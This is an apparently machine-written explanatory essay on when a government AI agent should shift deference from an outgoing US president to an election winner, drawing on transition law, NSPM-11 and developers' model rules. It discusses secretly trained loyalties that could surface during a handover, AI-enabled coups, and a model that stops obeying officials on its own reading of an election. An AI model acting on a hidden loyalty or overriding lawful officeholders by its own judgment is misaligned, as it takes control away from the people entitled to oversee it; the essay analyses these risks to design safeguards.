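# When an AI system should switch its deference from an incumbent to an election winner

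## Why would an AI need to know when an election winner takes over?

An American president who loses an election or does not run again stays in office for about eleven weeks after the vote. The president keeps every power of the office during those weeks, and federal staff work for the president while they prepare for the winner, who has none of those powers yet. The staff manage this mostly by custom. An AI system that does part of their work may have learned some of that custom in training, but the people who build and run it shouldn't count on that. They have to decide whose instructions the system follows during a handover, and which event changes that.

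Suppose it is 20 December 2028 and the incumbent's party has lost the presidency. (The incumbent is the person who holds the office now, whether or not they stood in the election.) A federal agency prepares its grants with an AI agent, a program built on a language model that carries out long tasks with little supervision. In the morning, one of the incumbent's appointees tells the agent to finish a five-year funding agreement in time for signature on 12 January. In the afternoon, a member of the winner's transition team, which prepares the new administration, tells the agent to send over the cost estimates behind the agreement, hold the agreement until 20 January, and start drafting the programme that will replace it.

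Human staff were in a similar position in December 2020, after Joe Biden had beaten Donald Trump. Biden's transition team wanted help with the next budget from the career staff of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), who stay on from one president to the next. Roll Call's *Budget process, COVID spending being undermined by OMB, Biden transition says* (2020) reports that the team pointed to past transitions in which those staff had worked with an incoming administration, and that it warned of delay. Trump's budget director, Russ Vought, refused. In a letter reported in Axios' *Biden team says White House budget office not cooperating with transition* (2020), he wrote that OMB had taken more than 45 meetings with the transition team and given it facts about current programmes, but that its staff would work on Trump's policies until the administration's last day. He would not use them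 to write proposals that would dismantle that work. MeriTalk's *OMB Director Pushes Back on Biden Transition Complaints* quotes this refusal at more length. Vought was willing to have staff inform the winner's team but not work for it. He was also a party to the dispute, which is part of the problem with letting whoever is in charge at the time decide how much help staff may give.

### Deference, and what can change hands

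Deference means following a person's lawful directions, within the powers of an office, over anyone else's. The directions must be lawful because a change of president doesn't make it right for an AI to carry out an illegal order. They must also fall within the powers of the office, which excludes a president's private errands and a candidate's campaign promises. The order of preference matters only when directions conflict, so an AI that gives the transition team a document under rules the incumbent has approved is still deferring to the incumbent. A trigger is the legal event at which the AI changes whom it defers to.

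The transition team's requests on 20 December concern three different things: access to information, a say over decisions that bind the next government, and command.

The request for the cost estimates is a question of access, and American law already gives the winner's side considerable access. The *Presidential Transition Act of 1963* (PTA), which Congress last amended in 2022, directs the president to negotiate a memorandum with each main candidate's representative by 1 October of an election year. The memorandum sets the conditions on which transition staff can reach an agency's employees, buildings and documents. After the vote, outgoing officials must also prepare a classified summary of threats, major military or covert operations and pending decisions on the use of force. The apparent winner, meaning the candidate who seems to have won before any official act has settled the result,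 should receive it as soon as possible. Members of the transition team must get clearance from their own leaders before they ask for nonpublic material, and must keep it confidential. Access can also have its own trigger. Under the budget-office guidance described in FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, once one candidate becomes the sole apparent winner, agencies share information only with that candidate's team. The request for the estimates may therefore well be proper, and to answer it the agent needs the memorandum and a reliable list of who is on the team.

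Holding the agreement until 20 January is harder. Presidents do a good deal in their last weeks that their successors have to live with. The Congressional Research Service (2016), which advises Congress, lists pardons, moving political appointees into permanent civil service posts, and "midnight rules", which are regulations that an administration issues shortly before it leaves. An outgoing president may also submit a budget or leave that to the successor. The winner has no legal power to stop any of this, and there is only advice on how to handle it. The *Agency Transition Guide 2020*, from the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit organisation that helps with handovers, advises agency staff to balance the outgoing administration's prerogatives against the incoming team's freedom of action. An experienced civil servant can use that advice, but it is nearly useless as an instruction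 to a program because it leaves out which decisions count and how much weight each side gets. It does suggest that the incumbent can be limited without giving the winner any power. For example, the agent could decline to complete an irreversible commitment in January without taking orders from the transition team.

Drafting the replacement programme is a matter of command, and the law on command is close to absolute. Herz and Shaw (2021) point out in *Transition Administration* that a president-elect cannot sign or veto laws, issue executive orders, appoint officers or command the military, and that transition staff take no oath and have no formal governmental authority of their own. Command passes all at once, at noon on 20 January, under the Twentieth Amendment to the Constitution.

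As an exception, the PTA lets an agency head lend an employee to the transition staff, and during the loan the employee is responsible only to the apparent winner. An agency could presumably lend a copy of an AI agent on similar terms, isolated from the copy that serves the incumbent, although the clause refers to employees and Congress almost certainly didn't have software in mind.

### Why there is a gap, and how officials get through it

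Part of the delay arises because the United States elects its president indirectly, through electors. Each state appoints as many electors as it has senators and representatives combined. Including those from the District of Columbia, there are 538 electors, so a majority is 270. Every state now appoints its electors by popular vote, so a ballot for a candidate is legally a ballot for a slate of people who will vote for that candidate. The electors, known together as the Electoral College, meet in their own states in December to vote, then send the results to Congress, which counts them in January. If nobody has a majority, the House of Representatives chooses the president.

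Every one of those steps takes time. The totals that appear on election night are estimates. Officials then carry out the canvass, in which they gather and check every valid ballot, including postal, overseas and provisional ballots. According to the Campaign Legal Center's *Electing the President*, no state finishes this on election day, and it can take several weeks even before any recount or lawsuit. In *The Rule of Law v. "Party Nature"* (2023), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein counts "three election days, not one": the popular vote, the electors' vote and the count in Congress. The later two are usually formalities that get little public attention, but the 2000 and 2020 elections were exceptions. In the first, the outcome turned on a Florida recount that the Supreme Court stopped on 12 December, six days before the electors met. In the second, Trump's supporters broke into the Capitol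 during the count in Congress.

The other part of the delay gives the winner time to organise an administration, plan its policies and prepare to take over national security, as Hogue (2024) sets out in *Presidential Transition Act*. Biden had more than 1,100 appointees ready to start on his first day, not counting those who needed the Senate's approval, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *2023 Agency Transition Guide* (2023).

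Officials normally get through a transition without a written rule about whom to obey. Herz and Shaw write that no law of transitions existed for most of American history, and that a lot still rests on norms, although Congress has added a fair amount of law over the past half century. The main norm is that the country has one president at a time, which outgoing and incoming presidents both repeat. Career staff at OMB "simultaneously but separately" support the president and brief the winner's team, in the words of the *Joint Statement on Proposed Staff Reclassifications in the Office of Management and Budget* (2020), and they begin work with the new appointees only at inauguration. Transition teams mostly ask questions and seldom try to give orders. An official who gets a strange request can call a superior, ask the agency's lawyers, or wait a day before acting.

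Both outgoing and incoming administrations have weakened the custom recently. In 2020 the head of the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that manages federal property and transition support, declined for several weeks to recognise Biden as the apparent winner. Biden did not get the president's daily intelligence briefing until 30 November, almost four weeks after the vote. Even after the GSA recognised him, some agencies were far more helpful than others. Herz and Shaw give career civil servants much of the credit for the real transition that happened anyway, but they call that protection incomplete. Four years later, Barrón-López and Schmitz reported in *How Trump's team is defying the norms of presidential transfers of power* that the winner's aides avoided many of the usual procedures and at first did not work with the GSA.

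For routine business in an undisputed handover, an AI agent can probably just obey whoever holds the right account. Agencies already control who can log in, and on 20 January the old appointees lose their accounts and the new ones get theirs. This approach fails if the people who manage the accounts have themselves taken a side. It also can't settle whether the five-year agreement should go ahead, because the appointee's account is still valid on 12 January and the order itself is valid. An official who misjudges the situation holds up or releases one file, but the same model may be at work in dozens of agencies, and a mistake about who is in charge would then appear in all of them on the same day.

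### The timetable for 2028–29

Four of the six dates below come from the chapter *Presidential Elections and Vacancies* (2023) in Title 3 of the US Code. The GSA date comes from the PTA, and the last date comes from the Twentieth Amendment.

| Date | Event | What happens | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 November 2028 | Vote | Voters in each state choose its electors | Title 3, §§1 and 21 |
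| Sunday 12 November 2028 | GSA five-day mark | From this day the head of the GSA may treat one candidate as the sole apparent winner, even if a rival has not conceded | PTA, §3(c) |
| Wednesday 13 December 2028 | State certificates due | Last day for each state's executive, normally the governor, to certify who its electors are | Title 3, §5 |
| Tuesday 19 December 2028 | Electors vote | Electors meet in their own states and vote for president and vice president | Title 3, §7 |
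| Saturday 6 January 2029 | Count | Congress counts the electors' votes from 1 p.m., and its presiding officer announces the result | Title 3, §15 |
| Saturday 20 January 2029, noon | Inauguration | The old president's term ends and the new one's begins | Twentieth Amendment |

Title 3 sets its November and December dates by weekday. Election day is the Tuesday after the first Monday in November, which is November 7 in 2028. Electors meet on the first Tuesday after the second Wednesday in December, which is December 19 that year, and the certificates are due six days earlier, on December 13.

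"GSA ascertainment," the GSA's decision to release federal transition support to a candidate, is easily confused with a "certificate of ascertainment," the document in which a state names its electors. The GSA has no role in issuing the certificate.

Some dates in the table can change. If every rival concedes, the remaining candidate becomes the apparent winner under the PTA without waiting for the fifth day. A state may extend its voting after an extraordinary catastrophe if its law already provided for this. Congress has moved the count five times since 1985, to dates between 4 and 9 January, and may move it again in 2029, when 6 January falls on a Saturday. An agent with "6 January" written into its settings could easily have the wrong date.

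### Four tests for a trigger

Any of these events could serve as a trigger, but an event that suits access to information may be a bad choice for command. Four questions help determine whether an event suits a given purpose.

When an AI system should switch its deference depends first on what authority each event legally transfers. Ascertainment by the General Services Administration gives the winner's team offices, money and access, but no power to give orders. All the powers of the presidency transfer at noon on 20 January. An AI system that gave the winner more than the law had so far given would itself be shifting power, whatever its designers intended.

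Events that could trigger the switch also differ in how final they are. A court order can replace a state's certificate at any time before the electors meet, so an agent that switched when the first certificate came out might have to switch back. Switching back would not undo any disclosures the agent had made in the meantime, or any signatures it had obtained.

It also matters who can delay or distort the event that triggers the switch. If the trigger depends on a decision by one of the incumbent's own appointees, the incumbent has leverage over the AI system. This is a realistic concern, since the GSA took weeks to recognize the apparent winner in 2020. Other events depend on governors, judges or members of Congress, who each have different reasons to stall. A switch set for noon on January 20 doesn't depend on anyone's decision.

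Last, the event has to be public enough for a machine to check. A certificate of ascertainment must carry the state's seal and at least one security feature, and the National Archives has to keep it open to public inspection. When the GSA settles on a single candidate, it must publish a written statement with its reasons within 24 hours. Both houses of Congress record the result of the count in their journals. A concession, by contrast, may be no more than a speech or a telephone call, which is hard for software to verify and easy to fake. An agent can use a clock to tell when it is noon on 20 January, but it would have to get the new president's name from one of the earlier records.

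## What do current rules for AI systems say about a change of government?

No published rule seems to specify when a government's AI systems should stop following one president and start following the next. The White House, the Pentagon and the companies that build the models have all written rules about whom an AI should obey, and researchers have proposed others. Most of these rules rank roles, such as commander, customer or user, and leave someone else to determine who holds each role. This rarely matters outside a handover, but during one it gives the people who make that determination a good deal of power.

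### NSPM-11 and the chain of command

The closest thing to a federal rule is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Donald Trump signed on 5 June. It replaced a memorandum of Joe Biden's and applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. In it, Trump ordered the Secretary of War (the defence secretary) to make sure the military adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command". The memorandum defines that chain as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control "to accomplish a lawful objective".

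"Succession" here almost certainly means the line from the president through the defence secretary to commanders in the field, not one president following another. The memorandum doesn't mention elections, transitions or inauguration. However, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), a summary for the press, refers to the "Constitutional chain of command", and the election winner has no place in that chain before noon on 20 January.

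The definition therefore probably identifies the right commander in an undisputed handover. It is much less useful if two people claim the office, because each would say that the Constitution had properly designated them, and the memorandum names no document or institution that an AI system could use to decide between them. Unlike a human officer, who can consult colleagues, lawyers and the news, an AI system has only the sources its operators have connected it to.

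A long task can also outlast the authority of the official who ordered it. Suppose that on 15 January 2029 a deputy secretary tells an agent to negotiate a set of supply contracts over the next three weeks, and then leaves office on the 20th. By the time the agent signs the contracts, the deputy secretary is no longer in the chain of command. Government orders normally stay in force until someone revokes them, so the agent may be right to carry on. But human staff would mention the job to their new boss in the first few days, and an agent will do this only if someone has built it to.

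The definition also gives little guidance on access to information. Members of the transition team are outside the chain of command, but under the PTA they may be entitled to some of an agency's information. A system that answered only to people in the chain would need one of the incumbent's officials to approve each disclosure, or a class of disclosures in advance. The PTA's memorandum of understanding could serve as that approval, but someone would have to turn it into settings for the system.

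*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments of the memorandum by Nguyen and Horowitz, two fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, approves of its emphasis on human responsibility, which he traces from the public through the president to the troops. The memorandum's own opening traces the chain back to "our democratic process". That is a fair account of where a president's authority comes from, but after a November election, a model that reasoned from it could wrongly conclude that the incumbent's orders count for less because the people have chosen someone else. Those orders have the same legal force as they did before the election. The formal definition is safer here than the rhetoric around it because it covers only the people who exercise authority, not the voters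 who gave it to them.

### Who can change the system, and who can change the rule

A clause about suppliers may matter more in a handover than the definition does. White House policy under NSPM-11 is that no company may have the ability to disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, links this policy to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic would not drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude in lethal autonomous weapons and in domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon demanded use for "all lawful purposes", designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers.

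In a transition, the clause rightly stops a company from choosing between an incumbent and a winner by switching a system off or quietly retraining it, since no election gives a company that choice. But until noon on 20 January, "the government" means the incumbent's officials. If a system needs an update to recognise the new president, and the supplier has to install it in advance, the outgoing administration has to approve it. An administration that disputed the result could withhold approval by doing nothing.

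A supplier might avoid this by building a model that works out for itself who is president, but that would be commercially risky. Under NSPM-11, agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with its policies, and those policies require systems to be "steerable, and controllable". If a model stopped taking an official's orders because of its own reading of an election, it would seem uncontrollable to many officials, even if its reading was right.

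The incumbent can also change the rule itself. Trump replaced Biden's memorandum by signing another, and a president who had just lost an election could redefine the chain of command in the same way. NSPM-11 creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so the winner could not sue over it. No memorandum can override the Twentieth Amendment, so the incumbent could not extend the term of office this way, but could change what AI systems had to check in the last weeks of the term.

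Both Nguyen and Horowitz look to Congress. Nguyen argues that nobody has settled whether the AI company, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what counts as lawful. He wants Congress to write the memorandum's main elements into defence and intelligence legislation. His immediate concern is surveillance and weapons, but the same gap affects the chain of command, which by definition exists to accomplish a *lawful* objective. In the last days of a disputed transition, the dispute may be about whether an order is legal. Horowitz is more worried about whether officials will follow the rules. He writes that a framework built on human accountability only works if the people who enforce it respect checks and balances.

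NSPM-11 doesn't cover most of the government. It doesn't apply to the agent that prepares grants in a civilian agency, unless the agency also has a national security role. Trump ordered a separate governance policy, due within 90 days, for AI in national security systems, and asked that it match OMB's rules for civilian systems where appropriate. An instruction about handovers would fit naturally in either set of rules. Trump also ordered a classified annex, which could already contain such an instruction, though the public couldn't know.

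### The weapons directive

Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. Later that month the new version was still not public, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo (*미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*). The Romanian newspaper Adevărul (*SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*) described the revision as still under way.

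The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is therefore still the public version. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must complete an attack within a time, place and other constraints consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get more input from the operator before continuing.

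The policy assumes that everyone knows who the commander is, which is usually reasonable for a weapon. Military officers don't leave with the president, so the colonel in charge of a missile battery on 19 January is most likely still in charge on the 21st. A change of president affects the weapon through the people who command it, and they can hear the news, ask questions and refuse an illegal order.

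That protection weakens as software takes over the work in between. *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that chooses targets and directs forces, as well as the drone or missile that strikes. They expect such software to operate soon without a human in the loop. If the Pentagon accepts their definition, the directive would cover systems much closer to the top of the chain of command, where it matters more who the president is. The paper is about fighting wars and does not discuss elections.

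The current directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that aren't weapons, which excludes nearly everything an agency in Washington would use an AI agent for. Even for autonomous weapons, a new commander-in-chief is not among the changes that require another review. The Pentagon requires senior officials to review a modified weapon again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those they approved.

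The rule about breaking off is the most useful one to borrow. An agent that can't tell whether an instruction comes from someone who still holds office could stop and ask a person. This would work well for a grant that can wait a week, but it would be dangerous for an air defence system. It would also let anyone who could create doubt about an election halt government business. A rule telling agents to pause would need to list the tasks that can safely wait.

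The updated Pentagon directive may require less human control. According to Adevărul, which draws on Washington Post reporting, American and Russian diplomats at UN talks in September secured the removal of a provision that a human should check targets chosen by AI before an attack. Segye Ilbo, also citing the Post, reports that the deleted provisions resembled parts of the Pentagon's existing directive. The update could completely change how much people decide without addressing which people decide. Trump also ordered annual reviews of the directive, so the Pentagon should have at least one more opportunity to address handovers before the November 2028 vote.

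### The developers' rules

AI companies write their own rules about whom a model should obey, and a model's habits come mostly from its training, not from government orders. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026 and used in training, lists three kinds of "principals" whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, the operators who build products with the model, and the users who talk to it. A person's role in the conversation decides which kind they are, so a president who typed a question into Claude would be a user like anyone else.

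In the grants example, the agency would be the operator and the incumbent's appointee would be a user. The agency is still the operator after noon on 20 January, so the change of government affects Claude only when the agency changes its instructions or its list of users. A transition team member with an account from the agency would also be a user, and the three categories alone would not place either user above the other. Anthropic does allow an operator to give users authority over different matters, as when a company lets one manager decide on design and another on spending. An agency could use this to give the transition team access to information but no say over decisions, though it would have to write that instruction itself.

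Anthropic ranks being "broadly safe" above helpfulness to operators and users. Being broadly safe means not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI, and the people entitled to this oversight are "appropriately sanctioned humans". This phrase has the same problem as "properly designated" in NSPM-11, because both sides in a disputed handover would say that the law had sanctioned them.

The constitution's guidance on power is more relevant to elections. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people gained the power through a fair process, such as winning an election, whether the power remains subject to checks such as courts and a free press, and whether they are acting openly. This would give Claude strong grounds to refuse an incumbent who asked for help cancelling the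 count in Congress. But it gives little guidance for an ordinary transition, in which the incumbent still holds power legitimately, the winner has a legitimate claim to the next term, and they disagree about something like a funding agreement.

Anthropic generally prefers to train good judgment into Claude over giving it strict rules. It makes exceptions when mistakes would be serious enough that people need to be able to predict what the model will do, when the model's own judgment may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate it. All three conditions apply to a change of government, so Anthropic's reasoning supports a fixed rule here. Anthropic also says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit its constitution for Claude, so an agency using one of them can't assume that the constitution describes that model.

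OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, ranks instructions in a similar way. In the September 2025 version, OpenAI's own fundamental rules come first, followed by its system-level instructions, then those of the developer who builds the product, and then those of the user. Default guidelines, which any of them can change, come last. OpenAI calls this ranking a "chain of command", but unlike a military one, it depends on the channel through which a message arrives, not on the sender's office.

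Under the Model Spec, instructions in a document or web page that a model reads have no authority by default. An agent could look up a state's certificate of ascertainment and treat it as evidence of who won that state, but it would need an instruction from the developer before acting on it. The same rule protects the agent against a forged announcement that a new president has taken over. It also means the developer has to decide beforehand which records count and what the agent should do in response to each.

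### How a model finds out who won

A model's training data stops at some date, but people go on using the model for months or years afterwards. A model whose data ended in December 2028 might be able to name the winner of the election but still answer questions in March 2029 as though the previous president were in office, because its data would not cover the inauguration.

Anthropic has already told a model about a change of government. Companies usually place standing instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation, and Anthropic publishes the ones for its Claude apps. In 2025, Anthropic used some of these prompts to tell Claude that Donald Trump had won the November 2024 election and, separately, that he was now president and had taken office on 20 January 2025. It included this information only so that Claude, which would otherwise have been out of date, could answer questions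 correctly.

It was sensible to keep who won separate from who holds the office, and a government system would need to do the same. The two are different people for about eleven weeks, and an agent with only one entry for "the president" would be wrong about one of them. With two entries, an agency could give each different permissions, for instance by letting the winner's team see briefing papers while the incumbent's appointees still approved contracts.

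For a chatbot, it hardly matters if a company's employees enter the election winner's name a week late, because the result is that some users get a wrong answer. If that line in the prompt determined whose orders an agent followed, the person who edits it could delay a transfer of power or bring it forward. For a military system, the supplier would also need the government's approval to make a material change, and it is unclear whether one new line in a prompt would count as material. An agency could reduce the risk by having the system check an official record itself, or by requiring officials from more than one institution to confirm the change.

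### Proposals for AI that is loyal to the law

Some researchers want the law to determine whom an AI follows. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, should obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Such an agent would be loyal to the person it works for but would refuse instructions that break the law. The proposal depends on language models now being able to read ordinary legal text, whereas earlier scholars had mostly imagined that programmers would translate a few rules into code.

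In a handover, the agent would first identify the office that has the power to give the instruction, then find out who holds that office at that moment, and then check that the instruction is within the office's powers and breaks no other law. On 20 December, the appointee's order to finish the funding agreement would pass these checks, because the incumbent's administration still has the power to make grants. The transition team's order to put the agreement on hold would fail, because nobody on the team holds an office. If the appointee sent the same order at one minute past noon on 20 January, the agent should decline it, unless the new administration had kept the appointee on. Programmers would not need to enter the handover date, because the Twentieth Amendment sets it.

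The weak point is determining who holds the office, which is a question of fact as well as law. Even an agent with perfect legal reasoning would confidently follow the wrong person if its system prompt still named the previous officeholder. In a disputed election, the agent would also have to choose between legal arguments that judges might still be considering, and there are serious objections to letting an AI interpret the law for itself.

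The law-following approach also does little to limit a lawful incumbent. A five-year agreement signed in January is normally legal, even if it is awkward for the next government. Designers who want an agent to be more careful with such commitments after an election have to add that restriction and define a separate trigger for it.

Researchers at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the effects of advanced AI, reach similar conclusions by considering the danger of a coup. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that anyone who wants to seize power, or keep it illegally, has always needed many other people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to process paperwork, and if enough of them refuse, they can stop the attempt. If AI systems loyal to one leader do that work, the leader no longer needs the people who might have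 refused.

Davidson and colleagues therefore want government AI systems to follow the law and refuse to assist a coup, with no special loyalty to a head of state. They also want developers to check for secret loyalties, which someone could train into a model while making it appear neutral. A transition is a likely time for such a loyalty to surface. A system that secretly favored the incumbent might behave perfectly for the four years before, because the incumbent would also be the lawful officeholder.

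Their argument is usually directed at incumbents, but it counts equally against obeying a winner who doesn't yet hold the office. It is safer to make the system serve the office and update its record of who holds that office when the legal holder changes. Someone still has to tell the system who the holder is, and neither Davidson and colleagues nor O'Keefe and colleagues say which event after an election should settle that.

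## Can the apparent winner be recognised within days of the vote?

An AI system could change whom it defers to as soon as someone credible names a winner, which takes about a day in most elections. The news networks project a result, the loser concedes, and the General Services Administration (GSA) soon gives the winner's team access to federal support. Switching this early would give the winner the most time to prepare, but neither the networks, the loser nor the GSA has the legal power to decide who won.

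### Why election day names nobody

No federal official adds up the states' votes on election night, and the states themselves have only partial totals. Polling places report unofficial figures to their counties, which publish them. *Ascertaining the President-Elect Under the Presidential Transition Act* (Morley, 2022) describes these early figures as rushed and sometimes wrong. Many states accept postal ballots that arrive after election day, in some cases up to 20 days later. Voters who cast provisional ballots may have several more days to show identification. Most counties finish their canvass, when they catch mistakes such as swapped figures or an uncounted batch of ballots, by mid-November.

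The late ballots can also favour one side. Morley cites research by Edward Foley, who found that the lead can change between election night and the final canvass, and that these changes have mostly helped Democrats in recent elections. Trump led in Pennsylvania and Georgia on election night in 2020 but lost both as officials counted the remaining ballots. An AI that relied on election-night totals would therefore tend to err in the Republicans' favour, a serious fault in a system that is supposed to be neutral.

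One fix is to trust early totals only where the margin is very large. Morley suggests a perhaps overly cautious threshold of 15 points, and finds that more than half the states would have met it in 2020. But the states that decide a close election would fail it almost by definition. Election day is useful for starting a countdown, as it does under the PTA, but not for determining whom an AI should follow.

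### What a projection or a concession is worth

A projection is a news organisation's judgement that one candidate's lead in a state is safe. It has no legal force, and careful organisations can disagree about it for days. Baron (2022), in *Ascertaining the President-Elect*, recounts that Fox News and the Associated Press called Arizona for Biden in 2020 well before their competitors did. The Associated Press did not call Georgia until 19 November, after a hand count, although several networks had called it on the 13th. An agency that wanted its AI to follow "the media" would have to choose which outlets counted and how many had to agree. It would also give private companies a role in the transfer of power that no law provides for.

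A concession is better evidence because it comes from the person with the most reason to deny the result. For most of American history it was only a custom. Conceding does not forfeit any votes, stop the electors from meeting or prevent courts from hearing cases. Richard Nixon conceded to John F. Kennedy in 1960, but lawsuits and allegations of fraud continued for weeks. Even so, some of the members of Congress who debated the Presidential Transition Act three years later treated Kennedy's victory as having been clear at the time. Morley attributes this mainly to Nixon's concession.

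Since 2022, a concession has had one legal effect. Under the PTA, once all but one of the eligible candidates have conceded, the remaining one becomes the apparent winner. Eligible candidates are those of the major parties, plus anyone else the head of the GSA judges to be a principal contender. A minor candidate's refusal to concede therefore doesn't delay recognition of the winner, but an eligible rival can delay it simply by staying silent.

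Network calls and a candidate's concession both proved unreliable on election night in 2000. The contest between Al Gore, then vice president, and George W. Bush came down to Florida. According to Baron, the major networks called the state for Gore before 8 p.m. Eastern time on 7 November, but it soon became clear that the call was premature. Early on the 8th they called it for Bush. Gore telephoned Bush to concede, but on the way to give his speech he learned that Bush's lead was shrinking. He then withdrew his concession, and the networks retracted their call for Bush.

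An AI agent that followed either the networks or Gore's call would have switched to Bush in the small hours and switched back soon afterwards. Morley argues that a public concession settles the matter as long as the candidate doesn't retract it, but nobody can know on the night whether the candidate will. A designer who wanted to use concessions would do better to require a public statement and then wait a day or two. The PTA has no waiting period, and its rules on the apparent winner do not define a concession or cover its withdrawal.

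### How GSA ascertainment works

The GSA's administrator decides whether to release transition support. The president appoints the administrator, subject to Senate confirmation, and can dismiss them at will. Congress gave this decision to the head of a property and procurement agency because it expected the decision to be trivial. The bill's sponsor, Dante Fascell, told the House in 1963 that the Secret Service had never had difficulty working out who had won. Another supporter, Clarence Brown, predicted a "necktie party", meaning a lynching, for any administrator who attempted "funny business".

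Until 2022 the administrator had very little to go on. The PTA released support to the "apparent successful candidates", "as ascertained by the Administrator", and it had no criteria, no deadline and, according to Morley, no review by the courts. He finds four possible readings of those words in the debates of the early 1960s:

- The administrator waits until the result is clear to everybody.
- The administrator predicts how the remaining recounts and lawsuits will end.
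- The administrator uses personal judgement.
- The administrator must accept the states' certified results as soon as they give someone a majority of the electors.

Waiting for everybody to agree on the winner could take forever, since many Republicans still believed in 2022 that Trump had won in 2020. Predicting lawsuits requires expertise in election law that the head of the GSA doesn't have, and relying on personal judgement invites pressure from the White House. The fourth reading, from Todd Zywicki, another law professor, is the easiest to apply. Morley objects that some states, including Georgia and Virginia, allow a recount only after they have certified the result.

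Morley proposes a sliding scale. A concession would be enough by itself. Without one, the administrator should look at each state separately and require a large lead early in the count and a smaller one later. Software could easily follow that rule if someone set the required leads, but Morley doesn't specify them.

Once the GSA recognises the winner, the winner's team gets office space, equipment, travel and communications, and money for staff and consultants. In 2020 the money came to $6.3 million, with another $1 million for training future appointees and producing a directory of the government. The team can send people into the agencies, and the winner is entitled to the classified summary of threats and operations. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) or another agency must check the backgrounds of the winner's choices for senior national security posts. In return, the team must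 disclose its donors and accept no more than $5,000 from any one of them for the transition.

None of this includes the power to direct anyone in government. Even using a government aircraft requires the sitting president's approval. In the letter that finally recognised Biden, GSA administrator Emily Murphy described her role as "extremely narrow" and added that she "does not pick or certify the winner" (Murphy 2020). Fascell told the House much the same in 1963.

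Recognition can still affect a dispute indirectly. One congressman warned in the 1963 debate that recognition would give a candidate "psychological and other advantages". Morley similarly argues that judges and election officials may be reluctant to rule against someone the government already calls the president-elect. He suggested a plainer title, such as "federal designee". In 2022 Congress replaced "President-elect" in the PTA's rules on support with "apparent successful candidate". The same concern applies to AI. If agents across the government all began to treat one candidate as the next president during a recount, they would make the result look settled when it wasn't.

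### Ascertainment before 2020

| Election | Vote | Concession | GSA recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 7 November | 13 December, after one withdrawn on 8 November | 13 December, 36 days after the vote |
| 2008 | 4 November | 4 November | No unusual delay |
| 2016 | 8 November | 9 November | No unusual delay |
| 2020 | 3 November | None | 23 November, 20 days after the vote |
| 2024 | 5 November | 6 November | 6 November, one day after the vote |

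The elections of 2008 and 2016 followed the normal pattern. John McCain conceded to Barack Obama on election night in 2008, and Hillary Clinton conceded to Trump the morning after the vote in 2016. Baron quotes Denise Turner Roth, who ran the GSA in 2016, as later saying that she considered the reports of major news outlets, the states' own counts and the concession, all of which her staff followed through the night. Nobody had told her to use those three, but this didn't matter in an easy year like 2016 because they all agreed.

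The result was disputed in 2000. Florida certified Bush as the winner by 537 votes on 26 November, and Gore went to court. David Barram, the administrator of the General Services Administration (GSA), refused to release the transition funds. According to Zywicki, whom Baron cites, Barram had first indicated that he would act once a candidate had a certified majority, but later said he was waiting for a concession or the end of the lawsuits. Two days after Florida certified, the Justice Department advised the White House that the Presidential Transition Act allowed support for only one "President-elect", so the GSA couldn't help both sides while it waited (Moss 2000, *Authority of the General Services Administration to Provide Assistance to Transition Teams*).

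Bush's team raised private money and carried on without government support. Barram released that support only after the Supreme Court had stopped the recount on 12 December and Gore had conceded on the 13th. The National Task Force on Election Crises' *Presidential Transition Improvement Act*, an explainer by a cross-party group of experts, dates the release to 13 December. That left Bush 38 days to prepare.

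### What the lost weeks cost in 2001

In passages that Baron quotes, the 9/11 Commission found that the election dispute and the 36-day delay "cut in half the normal transition period". It concluded that the lost time hampered the new administration in finding, clearing and confirming its senior officials. Bush did not have his deputy cabinet officers in place until the spring of 2001, and the important officials below them were not confirmed until the summer, if then.

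People often overstate this finding. Baron herself writes that the short transition contributed to the government's lack of preparedness for the attacks, but the passages she quotes don't go that far. The commission connected the delay to late appointments, but it also wrote that the Bush administration was "like others before it" in taking at least six months to get its team to work. The Senate has long been slow to confirm appointees, and a full transition would not have changed that. Still, an administration that starts its appointments a month late will probably finish them late too. A Congressional Research Service report that Baron cites found that Bush, short of time, narrowed his choices to people the Senate had confirmed before.

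An AI agent could help with some of this work, such as summarising an agency's programmes for the people about to run them. It could not have filled Bush's empty posts, because it would have had no power to nominate or confirm anyone.

### The delay of 2020

The major news organisations projected Biden's victory on 7 November 2020. Trump did not concede, and his campaign filed lawsuits in several states. His side eventually lost 61 of 62. Murphy, whom Trump had appointed, made no decision until 16 days after the projection.

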